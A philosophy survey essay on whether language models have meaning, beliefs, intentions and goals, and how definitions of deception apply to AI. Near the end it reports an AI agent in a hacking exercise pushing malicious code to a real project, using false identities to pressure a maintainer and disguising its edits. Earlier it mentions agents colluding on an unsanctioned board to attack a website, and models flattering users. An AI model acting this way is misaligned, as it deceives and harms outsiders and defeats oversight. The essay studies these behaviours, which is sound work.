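Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models' text has no literal meaning because literal meaning requires certain intentions and models lack them. They support the first premise with cases of ambiguity. In one, Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for a small flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what the object is, so they naturally take her to mean the sports equipment. Even so, Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false, which suggests that her intention settles what "bat" means here. They think the point applies to all words, since no string of letters means anything by itself.

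Hattiangadi and Schoubye think a chatbot's answers only seem meaningful. If an ant left a trail in the sand that spelled out Sita's sentence, people would automatically read it as if a competent English speaker had written it. They call this "ersatz meaning" and accept that people can learn true things from it.

The second premise looks weaker. For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, it is enough for Sita to intend to say something that her thought explains her words, even if the intention isn't conscious or explicit. They deny that models meet even this standard, partly because a model encodes "bat" the same way whichever meaning is relevant. That is true when the word first enters the network, but later layers update the encoding using the surrounding words. A feature for "accountant" that causes a model to write "an accountant" also seems close to what they require, as long as the feature is about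 accountants. So the premise depends on a theory of what makes a feature about something, and perhaps on whether text can connect a model to the world.

Other critics reject the first premise. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that words can get their reference from their history. Someone who has never heard of Peano might read on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. If she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, even though she knows nothing else about him. Language models learn from text in which names have such histories. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a name requires at least an intention to use it as others do. As Saul Kripke observed, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor.

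Lederman and Mahowald compare language models to photocopiers, which intend nothing but can produce a meaningful copy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a copier preserves an author's text, whereas a model writes something new. They also imagine a language with the same sentences as English but very different meanings. Training on it would produce the same model as training on English, so they conclude that models aren't sensitive to meaning. A defender of Mandelkern and Linzen could accept this and say that the difference in meaning comes from the history of the words, which is outside the model.

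In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) call meaning "a low bar". They argue that a proper theory of human language already covers chatbots, without assuming that chatbots have mental states. People's words can differ from what they mean to say. A passenger who says "turn left" when she means right has still told the driver to turn left. This view handles slips of the tongue better than the first premise does, although its defenders still need to explain what settles the meaning of Sita's "bat". If Stone and Stojnić are right, a chatbot can write a meaningful falsehood without intending anything, so the meaningfulness of its answer to Paul is no evidence that it meant to mislead him.

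## Whether belief and intention need consciousness or goals of one's own

*Can AI systems have free will?* treats whether AI systems have beliefs as "largely an empirical matter." Some philosophers think that no experiment on a chatbot's internal maps or plans could show that it has beliefs. They argue either that a state is about something only through its connection to conscious experience, or that machines only serve other people's goals. If either argument is sound, the university's chatbot can mislead Paul but not deceive him.

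### Does aboutness depend on experience?

The argument from consciousness runs:

1. Beliefs and intentions are about things in their own right, not just because somebody interprets them that way.
2. A state is about something in its own right only if it is conscious or suitably connected to its owner's conscious states.
3. Present machines have no conscious states.
4. So present machines have no beliefs or intentions.

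The second premise comes from phenomenal intentionality theory, which explains aboutness by conscious experience. On this theory, someone who has the experience of seeing a red cube thereby represents a red cube. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016), most defenders hold a moderate version, in which every state that is about something either is a conscious experience of this kind or gets its aboutness at least partly from such experiences.

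Some of them argue that physical facts alone can't explain how specific thoughts are. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts, so nothing in a person's brain or surroundings seems to settle which of the two she is thinking about. A Martian who knew every physical fact about Earth couldn't tell, but the person herself can, supposedly because the two thoughts feel different. Philip Woodward argues more generally that causal relations alone cannot make one thing be about another.

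Searle uses the term "aspectual shape" for the way a thought represents its object. Lois Lane, for example, can think of the same man as Superman or as Clark Kent. Searle argues that no unconscious physical or functional fact could determine which way she is thinking of him, so an unconscious state has an aspectual shape only if it is a disposition to produce conscious states. He calls this the connection principle.

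A functionalist can answer Searle by pointing out that the two thoughts play different roles. When Lois thinks of the man as Clark, she expects to find him at his desk, and when she thinks of him as Superman, she expects him to fly. The rabbit argument is harder to answer, but it assumes that thoughts have definite contents which the physical facts leave open, so anyone who explains those contents by consciousness must deny that consciousness is physical. It also requires abstract thoughts to have distinctive feelings. Robert Wilson tested this by thinking that George Bush was president, which brought to mind images of a speech. After a short break, he had the same thought again and noticed nothing like that.

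Even if the theory is true of people, it may not extend to machines. Its defenders usually claim that it holds for all actual states, not all possible ones, and their evidence comes from creatures that have experiences. A chatbot with beliefs and no experiences would be a counterexample to the theory, so they can't rule one out just by citing it. *Consciousness is underived intentionality* (Bourget, 2010) defends the stronger claim needed to rule one out, that all possible states with underived aboutness are conscious.

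Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, doubts that consciousness would be enough either. A conscious person can copy hieroglyphs without knowing what they mean, so a conscious chatbot might not mean anything by its text.

The third premise is also disputed. Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* reports that researchers at Anthropic think their systems may well be conscious, while the head of Microsoft AI calls this view misguided. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, interviewed in Nautilus' *Could AI Have Consciousness That Isn't Human-Like?* (2026), holds that consciousness requires a nervous system with large-scale rhythmic activity. He therefore accepts the third premise, but also says that AI systems can be "cognitively extraordinary" without any inner life. That is hard to reconcile with the second premise, unless cognition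 doesn't require aboutness.

### Sleep, prejudice and blindsight

While Steffi sleeps dreamlessly on Thursday night, she still believes there is a talk on Friday. Searle can say that she is disposed to think this consciously when she wakes up. Galen Strawson goes further: "To have a belief is not to be in any contentful mental state." On his view, having a belief is only being disposed to be in such a state.

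But the conscious thoughts a person is disposed to have can differ from what they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from Christopher Peacocke about a man who says he isn't sexist, and whose conscious thoughts agree, but who behaves in plainly sexist ways. Most people would say, based on his behavior, that he has sexist beliefs he is unaware of.

People with blindsight have damage to the main visual area of the brain and report seeing nothing in part of their visual field. If someone shines a light there and asks them to guess where it is, many do far better than chance. Some state in their brains seems to be about the light's position. It is less clear whether they have a belief about it, since they think they are only guessing.

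*Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality* (2023) calls the theory a "nonstarter" because so much aboutness is unconscious. This dismissal is too quick, because defenders can say that the blindsight state only works as if it were about the light, that it is an experience the patient doesn't notice, or that it gets its aboutness from her other, conscious states. The sleeper, the sexist and the patient are all conscious beings, so their cases show at most that a belief can exist without an experience of its own. They do not show that something with no experiences at all could have beliefs.

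One version of the theory would allow machines to have beliefs. Uriah Kriegel holds that a nonconscious state has a certain content if an ideal interpreter, who is perfectly rational and knows all the other relevant facts, would be disposed to ascribe that content to it. The relevant consciousness is then the interpreter's, so a chatbot's states could be about Friday's talk, although their aboutness would be derived. On the stricter versions, the chatbot would have no attitudes, only states that function like them.

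### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel gives consciousness a smaller role. He counts dispositions to feel among the dispositions that make up a belief. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous avoids buying them and feels revolted when she sees a pair. Suppose a creature avoided them in all the same ways but felt secret delight at the sight, or experienced nothing except the sound of a trumpet. Schwitzgebel expects people to hesitate to say that it finds them hideous.

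He concludes that a system with no experiences could be at best an in-between believer, with many but not all of a believer's dispositions. If he is right, an unconscious chatbot has a lesser kind of attitude rather than none. *AI Wellbeing* objects that he had given no argument that a theory including feelings explains more than one including only behaviour and inference. He later defended including feelings on practical grounds, because we ask what a friend believes partly out of care for what she feels.

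His term "belief\*" drops the feelings. He suggests that a language model believes\* that *p* if, roughly:

- it consistently says that *p* when asked
- it often brings *p* in where *p* is relevant to something else
- it rarely denies *p* or claims not to know
- it usually draws the obvious conclusions from *p* when they matter
- all of this stays fairly stable unless new evidence comes in.

We could likewise say that a system deceives\* Paul if it intentionally\* causes him to have a false belief that the system believes\* to be false. (Paul is conscious, so his belief needs no asterisk.) Most of what people fear about deception also applies to deception\*. Paul would still miss the talk, the chatbot could adjust its story if he mentioned a poster, and the university could predict that it would mislead him again.

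A system without consciousness would lack a liar's awareness of saying one thing while thinking another, and it would feel no guilt. Neither seems essential to deception, since a practised liar may deceive someone without thinking about it or feeling guilty. But the system might not deserve blame, if only beings with experiences can.

The conditions above also have trouble with consistent liars. Suppose the chatbot tells everyone who asks that there is no talk. Read literally, the conditions imply that it does not believe\* there is one, so it can't be lying\*. If Steffi told everyone the same thing, her private thoughts about the talk would help make it true that she believed there was one. The conditions for belief\* exclude such thoughts, so something else has to make it true that the chatbot believes\* there is a talk, such as its booking a room for the speaker, or an internal state that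 would lead it to answer truthfully if it had no reason to lie. Schwitzgebel allows for refinements to his conditions, and anyone using belief\* to study deception would need one that counts such behavior or internal states.

### Borrowed goals

The other argument would apply even to a conscious machine:

1. Something has beliefs and intentions only if it has goals of its own.
2. A goal is a system's own only if nobody else's purposes stand behind it.
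3. The goals of present machines all come from the people who build, train and instruct them.
4. So present machines have no beliefs or intentions.

The article in Information Age makes a version of this argument, starting from the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano's view that all mental states are about something. It adds that perceiving and thinking are things people do, because they are trying to pick out some aspect of the world. A mental state is therefore a task, and a task needs a goal. A thermostat regulates the temperature and a book contains words that refer to things, but neither has the goal of doing so.

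The article accepts that AI agents develop complex and unexpected subgoals, but calls these "literally meaningless" apart from the aims that people set. It compares them to a footballer's run past a defender, which would be mere activity if she weren't trying to score. On this view, a genuine agent has goals because it cares about something. If the argument is correct, current machines have no mental states at all.

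The argument's first premise is doubtful for belief. People who hear a sudden bang believe that something has happened, whether or not they were trying to find anything out. Intention is more closely tied to goals. So on a weaker version of the argument, the chatbot might have a belief about Friday but no intention regarding Paul. It could then be right or wrong about the talk, but it could not deceive anyone.

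### Orders, appetites and subgoals

Suppose a soldier broadcasts a false report of troop movements because her commander ordered her to. She didn't choose the goal and may think the war is pointless. She still intends the enemy to believe the report, and if they do, she has deceived them. So the second premise is false as stated. A defender of the premise can reply that she obeys for reasons of her own, such as staying out of prison or protecting her friends, and that a chatbot has no such reasons.

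Where a goal came from doesn't seem to determine whose it is now. Nobody chooses to get hungry or to fear pain. Natural selection produced these basic drives, and since it has no purposes, they are not borrowed from anyone, but it is hard to see why that should matter. If parents could edit an embryo's genes to produce a daughter who loved music, perhaps because they wanted a violinist in the family, she would love it no less than anyone else does.

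Some subgoals don't serve anybody's purposes. Nautilus describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in 2026, in which 1,200 of its AI agents, thought to be isolated from one another, found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. The agents may have been pursuing tasks people had given them, but nobody had asked for the attack.

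The football comparison supports the argument less than it seems to. The player runs past the defender only because she wants to score, but she still intends to get past him. Deceiving someone is usually a subgoal too. Suppose Steffi tells the chatbot to keep attendance below the room's fire limit, and it works out that it can do so by telling Paul there is no talk. The goal of limiting attendance is Steffi's, but she did not ask the chatbot to fool Paul. If the chatbot aims to give Paul a false belief as a means to that goal, it still has that aim even though the task came from Steffi.

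### What caring might require

Someone who holds that belief and intention require goals of one's own can drop the question of where goals come from and argue instead that machines don't care about anything. Whether that argument works depends largely on what caring is.

Kantians hold that reflection makes a goal one's own. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that people can step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives them a reason to act, and that a goal becomes theirs when they endorse it. This account fits the soldier, who could have refused. Chatbots also refuse some requests and write out their reasons, though it is disputed whether that is reflection or only a trained response. But the Kantian standard is too high a requirement for intention. A small child who hides a biscuit and says she hasn't got one intends to fool her father, even though she hasn't stepped back to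 examine her reasons. A machine that fell short of the standard would lack autonomy, and perhaps responsibility, but could still have intentions.

Biological accounts use self-maintenance as the standard instead. A bacterium keeps itself alive by swimming towards sugar, and it will die if it fails too often. A language model's weights will be the same tomorrow whether or not anyone acts on its output. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply a standard of this kind to language models and conclude that they are not autonomous agents, because a model is not the product of its own activity and does not generate its own norms or goals.

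People also have goals that don't help them survive, and some, such as a hunger striker's, threaten their survival. *Desire homuncularism* offers a way to connect such goals to simpler ones by proposing that complex desires about the world must be built out of simpler desires. It suggests that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, and perhaps language models, lack this structure and so don't "really care". This would not exclude every machine, since a robot that had to find its own electricity and repair itself might have something at stake.

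The hedonic theory of desire implies that caring requires a capacity for pleasure. If it does, the argument from consciousness applies again. *AI Wellbeing* replies that a person could conceivably want to do her duty and act on that desire without any pleasure.

### Desire in machines

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that reinforcement learning gives rise to goals and supervised learning does not. In supervised learning, which produces spam filters and translation tools, the trainer supplies the right output for each example. In reinforcement learning, the system tries something and receives a reward that depends on the result, so it comes to produce outputs because of what they lead to. Developers choose the rewards, but the system also learns to pursue things they did not choose. Since developers now also use reinforcement learning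 on chatbots, Butlin's account gives some support to the view that chatbots have goals.

Having a goal in this minimal sense may fall short of desire. In an earlier paper, summarized on his PhilPeople page, Butlin argues that even hunger is a basic drive rather than a desire. In his forthcoming handbook chapter, "Desire in AI", he weighs the arguments for and against attributing desires to various AI systems. He notes that many of these systems learn by reinforcement, and that similar learning is associated with desire in people and animals.

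In a 2026 talk, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, he asks what a state needs besides consciousness to feel good or bad. He starts from the idea that such a state represents things as good or bad, to be obtained or avoided. Investigators could look for such representations in a machine without first deciding whether it feels anything.

*Do LLMs Have Desires?* tested whether language models produce better work when doing so would bring about an outcome they have said they prefer, such as one that saves more lives. The models' work did not improve, although its quality did change when the prompt urged them to try harder, gave them a role or contained signs of harm. The test was not run on people, who might not write better for a good cause either. Still, the result suggests that instructions influence these models more than their stated preferences do, much as the borrowed-goals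 view would predict.

That would not prevent them from deceiving anyone. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* discusses a distinction that some philosophers of wellbeing draw between genuine desires and others, such as compulsions. If only genuine desires require experience, machines without it could still have the other kind. A compulsive liar may get nothing she cares about from her lies, but she still intends people to believe them. *Resources for Chapter 3*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses "want" in an even less demanding sense, for reliably steering the world towards certain outcomes and adapting to obstacles, with or without feelings. So even if a chatbot could never care whether Paul went to the talk, it might still aim to make him believe there wasn't one.

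## Definitions of deception and what each demands of the deceiver

The traditional definition of deception sets four conditions: success, falsity, the deceiver's own belief, and intention. Philosophers have proposed changes to all four, and several writers on AI have tried to replace or drop the last two, which concern the deceiver's mind.

### The traditional definition, clause by clause

Deceiving someone requires success. If Paul doesn't believe Steffi when she says there is no talk, she has only tried to deceive him. But she could also succeed by preserving a false belief he already has. Suppose Paul thinks there is no talk and is about to check the calendar, but Steffi assures him that he is right, so he doesn't check. Many philosophers would amend the definition to cover this case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes "negative" deception, such as hiding part of a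 newspaper so that someone never learns of a distant earthquake. This is less clearly deception, since the reader is ignorant rather than mistaken.

The way the deceiver produces the belief also seems to matter. Andrew doesn't deceive Ben if he makes him believe in vampires by operating on his brain, but he does if he writes a book of bogus evidence that convinces Ben. Some philosophers therefore add that the victim must form the belief based on evidence the deceiver supplied.

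On the traditional definition, the belief must also be false. If Steffi tells Paul there is no talk, not knowing that the speaker has cancelled, she has not deceived him about the talk, though she meant to. Philosophers who accept negative deception have to relax this condition, because hiding the newspaper causes no false belief.

The condition about the deceiver's own belief is more controversial. Suppose Michael doesn't know whether a bridge is safe, but he convinces Gertrude that it is, and it turns out to be dangerous. On the traditional definition he hasn't deceived her, because he didn't believe that it was dangerous. Thomas Carson thinks Michael has deceived her, and requires only that the deceiver not believe the claim to be true. This matters for machines, because a system with no beliefs would automatically meet Carson's condition, though it would still have to meet the condition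 about intention.

Some philosophers drop the requirement of intention too. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan allow that people can deceive one another by accident. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) takes a middle position: behaviour is deceptive if and only if its function is to mislead. This definition covers deception by animals and plants, most of which can't form intentions. It still excludes mistakes, because misleading people is not their function. Artiga and Paternotte had already defended a functional account for biology in *Deception* (2017).

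### Lies, misleading truths and indifference

On the traditional definition, lying means making a statement to another person that the speaker believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. A statement can be a lie even if no one believes it. Deception occurs only if the other person ends up with a false belief, but it doesn't require a statement. For example, someone can deceive a thief by packing a suitcase in full view so that he thinks the house will be empty.

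People can also deceive by saying true things. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, imagines a politician who says some people may have to pay higher taxes under her plan, when she knows everyone will. In an old joke, Pavel truthfully tells Trofim that he is going to Pinsk so that Trofim, who distrusts him, will conclude that he is going to Minsk.

Philosophers dispute whether people can lie without trying to deceive. In one example, a student who cheated tells the dean that he didn't. He knows the dean won't believe him, but also that the dean punishes only students who confess. Carson calls this a lie, but it isn't one on the traditional definition, because the student doesn't intend the dean to believe him.

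Michael's assurance to Gertrude about the bridge differs because he speaks without regard for whether it is true. By the traditional definition, he isn't lying, since he doesn't believe his statement is false. Seana Shiffrin holds instead that anyone who flatly asserts something while agnostic about it is lying. A chatbot that writes whatever sounds plausible may resemble Michael in its beliefs, but it may not want anyone to believe anything, whereas Michael wanted Gertrude to believe him.

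### Deception as a move in a game

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, turned Carson's version of the definition into conditions that an investigator can check from behaviour. A structural causal game is a diagram of the players' decisions, their payoffs and the facts that affect them, with arrows for causes. It allows the investigator to work out what a player would have done if something had been different. The definitions are roughly these:

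- An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knows the proposition is true, and would have acted differently had it known it was false.
- An agent intends an effect if it would have chosen differently had the effect been certain anyway. (This is close to the formal test of intention described earlier.)
- S deceives T about a proposition if S intends to bring about T's decision, T falsely believes the proposition, and S does not believe it.

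The main example is a war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only she knows which. She retreats or holds her ground, and then an attacker decides whether to attack. He wants to attack only if she is weak. She gets 2 points if he doesn't attack, and 1 point for holding if she is strong or retreating if she is weak. Suppose he attacks only defenders who retreat. A weak defender then gets 1 point for retreating and 2 for holding, so she bluffs. He has no reason to change his policy, because nine out of ten defenders who hold their ground are strong.

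The weak defender meets the condition about intention, since she would have retreated if the attacker had never been going to attack. He falsely believes that she is strong, because he acts as though he knew it and would have attacked if he had known she was weak. She also meets the condition that she doesn't believe she is strong, but only because she holds her ground whether she is strong or weak. By the behavioural definition, she therefore has no belief about her strength, even though she can see that she is weak, so the definition can fail to capture what a bluffer knows. She counts as a deceiver only because Ward and colleagues adopted Carson's weaker condition.

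The definition correctly excludes honest mistakes. A tennis umpire who misjudges a ball and calls it in gives the player a false belief, but he believes it himself. A submarine crew honestly reports the position of a minefield to another submarine, but noise garbles the message. The crew wanted the other submarine to avoid the mines, so they did not intend the decision that their message produced.

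### The effect on the listener

Tarsney leaves the speaker's mind out of the definition:

*A statement deceives someone about a question if it tends to take her beliefs further from what she would endorse in semi-ideal conditions.*

A person is in semi-ideal conditions if she has seen all the publicly available information relevant to the question and has had enough time to think it over. Suppose Nadia's credence in a claim is 0.4 and would be 0.6 in those conditions. A statement that lowers her credence to 0.3 or raises it to 0.9 is deceptive, because either change leaves it 0.3 away from 0.6 instead of 0.2.

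A simpler standard would compare a listener's beliefs with the truth. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng et al., 2025) measures deception by how far those beliefs move from the truth, and finds that this matches people's judgements better than other measures do. Tarsney avoids such standards because they would allow a system to manage people's beliefs for their own good. For example, it could hide evidence about a vaccine's side effects so that people reach the justified conclusion that vaccines are generally safe.

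A definition that relies on public information may count a truthful statement as deception, though. Suppose Friday's speaker has cancelled, but every poster and web page still advertises the talk. If a chatbot has seen the private email about the cancellation and truthfully tells Paul there is no talk, it would seem to be deceiving him by this definition, because everything publicly available would lead him to believe there is one.

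### False beliefs that serve a goal

Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, begins with a minimal condition, on which a system is capable of deception if it can cause false beliefs, or prevent true ones, and does so because this serves its goals. Dung uses "goals" to mean whatever goals are useful to attribute to the system when predicting its behavior. They need not be separate states that combine with beliefs to select an action.

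Dung then compares systems that meet this condition along five dimensions: skilfulness, learning, inclination to deceive, explicitness (whether the system has explicit internal representations) and situational awareness (how much it knows about its circumstances). A crude system can therefore count as capable of deception and still be sharply distinguished from a sophisticated one.

Other writers on AI risk use similar conditions. Peter Park and colleagues, in the survey *AI Deception* (2023), define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to promote some outcome other than the truth. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), bases its definition on the theory of animal signals.

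### Generalised beliefs and desires

In 2026 Thormann, in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, kept the structure of the traditional definition but replaced its mental states with less demanding ones, called g-beliefs and g-desires. The idea develops Chalmers's suggestion that even a thermostat has attitudes in a generalised sense. Two states are a g-belief that *p* and a g-desire that *q* only if they meet both of these conditions:

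1. Together, they have the function of causing behaviour that tends to bring about *q* if *p* is true.
2. They can vary separately. The system could have a different g-belief with the same g-desire, or a different g-desire with the same g-belief, and either change would lead to different behaviour.

As in teleosemantics, a state gets its function from its history, here design, training or some other selection, so g-beliefs can be false.

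The second condition is needed to exclude objects such as tables. A table's four legs keep it stable so that people can sit at it, which might loosely satisfy the first condition, but the table can't remove a leg to keep people away. The second condition also excludes some animal warning calls, if a single state both registers the predator and triggers the same response every time.

By this test, a thermostat that reads 60 degrees and is set to 70 g-believes that the room is at 60 and g-desires that it be at 70. It turns the heating on, and would turn it off if the reading rose to 75 or someone lowered the setting to 50.

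With these states, Thormann defines strategic deception. An entity E strategically deceives an agent A if and only if:

1. E's behaviour causes A to g-believe something false, *p*, or prevents A from coming to g-believe that *p* is false.
2. E g-believes that *p* is false.
3. The behaviour results from E's g-attitudes, working as they function to work:
   - E g-desires that A g-believe *p* (or that A not g-believe that *p* is false).
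   - E g-believes that this behaviour will make A g-believe *p*.

If A is a person, ordinary belief can replace g-belief. The third condition takes the place of intention and has the same structure as Davidson's account. Thormann does not offer this as a definition for people, or for any machine that has real beliefs and intentions, because those states matter more in their case.

### Five cases

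Thormann uses several examples to compare definitions. The table adds the bluff from the war game, played by a trained program.

- **Mary.** It is Monday, but Mary's phone shows Tuesday and she believes it. John laughs at her for getting the day wrong. She hates it when he belittles her, so she shows him the phone, and he comes to believe that it is Tuesday.
- **The seahorse emoji.** There is no such emoji, but a model has learned from internet forums that there is one, and represents this as true. It tells a user so and links to a forum post, which convinces her.
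- **The opossum.** It plays dead whenever it perceives a predator, and the predator takes it for dead.
- **Flattery.** A model praises a user's bad idea because contradicting people led to low ratings in training. It has no aim concerning what the user believes.
- **The bluff.** A weak defender holds its ground, and the attacker leaves it alone.

| Case | Traditional definition | Ward and colleagues | Tarsney | Dung | Thormann |
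|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seahorse emoji | No | No | Yes | Yes, if the model's goal is to satisfy users | No |
| Opossum | No | No, if it would play dead regardless | Not covered, since it makes no statement | Yes | No |
| Flattery | No | No, if it would flatter regardless | Yes | Yes, if the user's false belief helps to win approval | No |
| Bluff | Yes, if the program has beliefs and intentions | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if it tracks what the attacker believes |

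Some of these verdicts need qualifying. Tarsney defines deceptive statements and Dung defines a minimal capability, so neither offers a full definition of deception. Dung also agrees that a system's beliefs, when it has them, matter more than whether a false belief serves its goals, so he need not accept the verdict on Mary.

Tarsney's verdict on the bluff is surprising, and it would be the same if the defender announced strength instead of making a move, provided that strong and weak defenders all made the announcement. The attacker's credence that the defender is strong would be 0.9 both before and after it. The bluffer doesn't change the attacker's beliefs but keeps him from learning the truth, which the traditional definition counts as deception only if deceiving someone can mean preserving a false belief.

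The formal definition is hard to apply to reflexes because it assumes an agent that chooses again whenever the causal game changes, which an individual opossum does not do. The opossum would play dead even if this particular predator were about to leave, but evolution might never have produced the reflex if predators had always left. Similarly, someone investigating the flatterer must choose between asking what the finished model would do if approval were guaranteed and asking what different training would have produced.

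On the functional accounts, the opossum deceives, because the function of playing dead is to mislead predators, but Mary does not. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* distinguishes conditioned reflexes like the opossum's from strategic deception. *Behavioral and Strategic Deception in Large Language Models* similarly distinguishes misleading outputs that are by-products of training from those that a model selects as a means to an end.

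### Should errors count?

What philosophers call the error condition requires a definition to distinguish deception from mere error. Tarsney's definition and Dung's minimal condition, applied as definitions of deception, both fail this requirement in Mary's case and the seahorse case.

Tarsney has reason to accept this, because a system that can persuade voters to support an authoritarian is dangerous whatever is going on inside it. He also thinks AI systems should meet stricter standards than people do, because they can mislead on a much larger scale. Regulation that depended on philosophers agreeing about machine belief might also be delayed for a long time. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that even old poker-playing computers harmed gamblers, and that this could be established without finding a deceptive intention in them.

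But the difference between error and deception affects what people should do next. If the chatbot misinformed Paul because the calendar was wrong, the university can correct the calendar, but if it aimed to keep him away, it may mislead him again even if the calendar is correct. Thormann argues that a system capable of strategic deception is especially dangerous because it can adapt its behaviour to the person it is deceiving. On this view, the behavioural definitions classify too many errors as deception.

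Behavioural standards can exclude some errors. *AgentDecept* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, counts an agent as deceptive if the record of its actions establishes that it materially misled the user. An agent that relies on a corrupted tool result is not deceptive if it had no reason to suspect the corruption, and withholding a fact counts as concealment only if the agent knew it. Under this standard, a chatbot that had read a wrong calendar would not be deceptive. The standard works less well when a model claims that a seahorse emoji exists, because the model picked up the claim in training, and the record of one conversation may not show whether it knew the claim was false.

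Definitions based on the deceiver's beliefs and intentions exclude honest mistakes more reliably, but applying them requires evidence of inner states. According to *a problem to solve before building a deception detector*, even much better interpretability might not be enough, because nobody knows how talk of beliefs and intentions relates to a model's algorithms. Researchers could still look for evidence of deception as Thormann defines it. They could train a probe to detect when a model represents someone as acquiring a false belief, check whether that representation is active as the model finishes a deceptive answer, and see whether disrupting it makes the model worse at deceiving.

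*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* concludes that behavioural definitions help classify risks but are too coarse to explain why a model misled someone, which seems right.

### Why a thermostat cannot deceive

A thermostat's g-beliefs and g-desires are all about temperature. A faulty thermostat that shows 60 degrees in a 70-degree room misleads the tenant, but it has no state about what she believes, so it can't g-desire that she believe the room is cold or g-believe that its display will convince her. If the landlord rigged the display, he is the one deceiving her.

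A strategic deceiver needs states about another agent's beliefs because it is trying to give that agent a false belief. These states also explain how Steffi can adapt her story when Paul mentions a poster, since she realises that he now has evidence against it. Language Log's *AI deception?* quotes the primatologists Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth, who make a similar point about monkeys. They argue that an animal can deceive others without attributing mental states to them, but that its behaviour can become far more flexible once it recognises that their beliefs may differ from its own.

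A sceptic might reply that a machine could track only what people do. It might represent that the words "no talk" keep Paul at home, but nothing about his beliefs. This could still be deception under Ward and colleagues' definition, because their first condition concerns the target's decision, but not under Thormann's. A poker program that bluffs on a fixed share of weak hands, without any state about what its opponent thinks, could therefore count as deceptive under the first definition but not the second. As Language Log notes, people wrote programs that bluff at poker for decades without treating them as having minds in the way they now treat chatbots.

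An investigator could test for the difference by changing what Paul is likely to find out. Suppose he tells the chatbot that a friend organising the talk will ring him that evening. If the chatbot has learned only which words keep people at home, nothing it has learned would lead it to change its answer. A chatbot that tracks what Paul believes could predict that the friend will contradict it, and say instead that the talk was cancelled an hour ago and the organisers may not have heard.

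## What deceptive behaviour in AI tests shows about belief and intention

To test a deception detector, researchers need examples they already know to be deceptive or honest. Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that there aren't enough of these. To label an example as strategic deception, someone has to establish what the model believed and intended, which is what the detector is supposed to detect.

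### Why examples are hard to label

A misleading answer may be a trained reflex. Suppose developers train a model to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice. The model misleads Alice, but it probably isn't trying to influence what she believes. Experiments can help distinguish such reflexes from intentional deception. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, may simply have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who obviously doesn't believe it, that explanation becomes more likely.

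A model may also be playing a role when it says something false. In one honesty test, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents. After a security breach, the President asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, which the test would count as dishonest. But Gemini also described its own posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. When the researchers asked who was most likely to write such a prompt, it often answered that an AI safety researcher was. If Gemini took the scene for fiction, it need not have wanted anyone to believe its answer.

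Finally, the prompt may change what the model believes. The researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a different company. Gemini said it was Qwen, which looks like a lie because in other conversations it says it is Gemini. But it was very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim under ordinary questioning. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have this effect. The researchers think the original prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself, so its answer may have been honest.

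One partial solution is to read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. If it writes that it plans to fool someone, researchers can usually label the answer deceptive. But this method mislabels deceptive answers as honest when the model doesn't write down its plan to deceive. Researchers can also look for deception that nobody set out to produce.

### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, came across such a case in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had given seven models a hacking exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. It had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse.

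In 10 of the 122 runs, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It created several false identities and used them to pressure the project's human maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. Semafor reports that the agent also told people the code was an innocent mistake. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

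Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone or forbidden it to. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led it to conclude that the exercise had no permitted solution, but it behaved the same way in other runs where it had the instructions it needed.

A reflex is an unlikely explanation. The false identities could add pressure only if the maintainer took them for separate people, and the agent had created them all itself. It also changed its story when someone became suspicious. This is good evidence that it aimed to produce false beliefs. (Whether it deceived the maintainer, on the traditional definition, depends on whether the maintainer believed in the false identities. Refusing the code doesn't settle that.)

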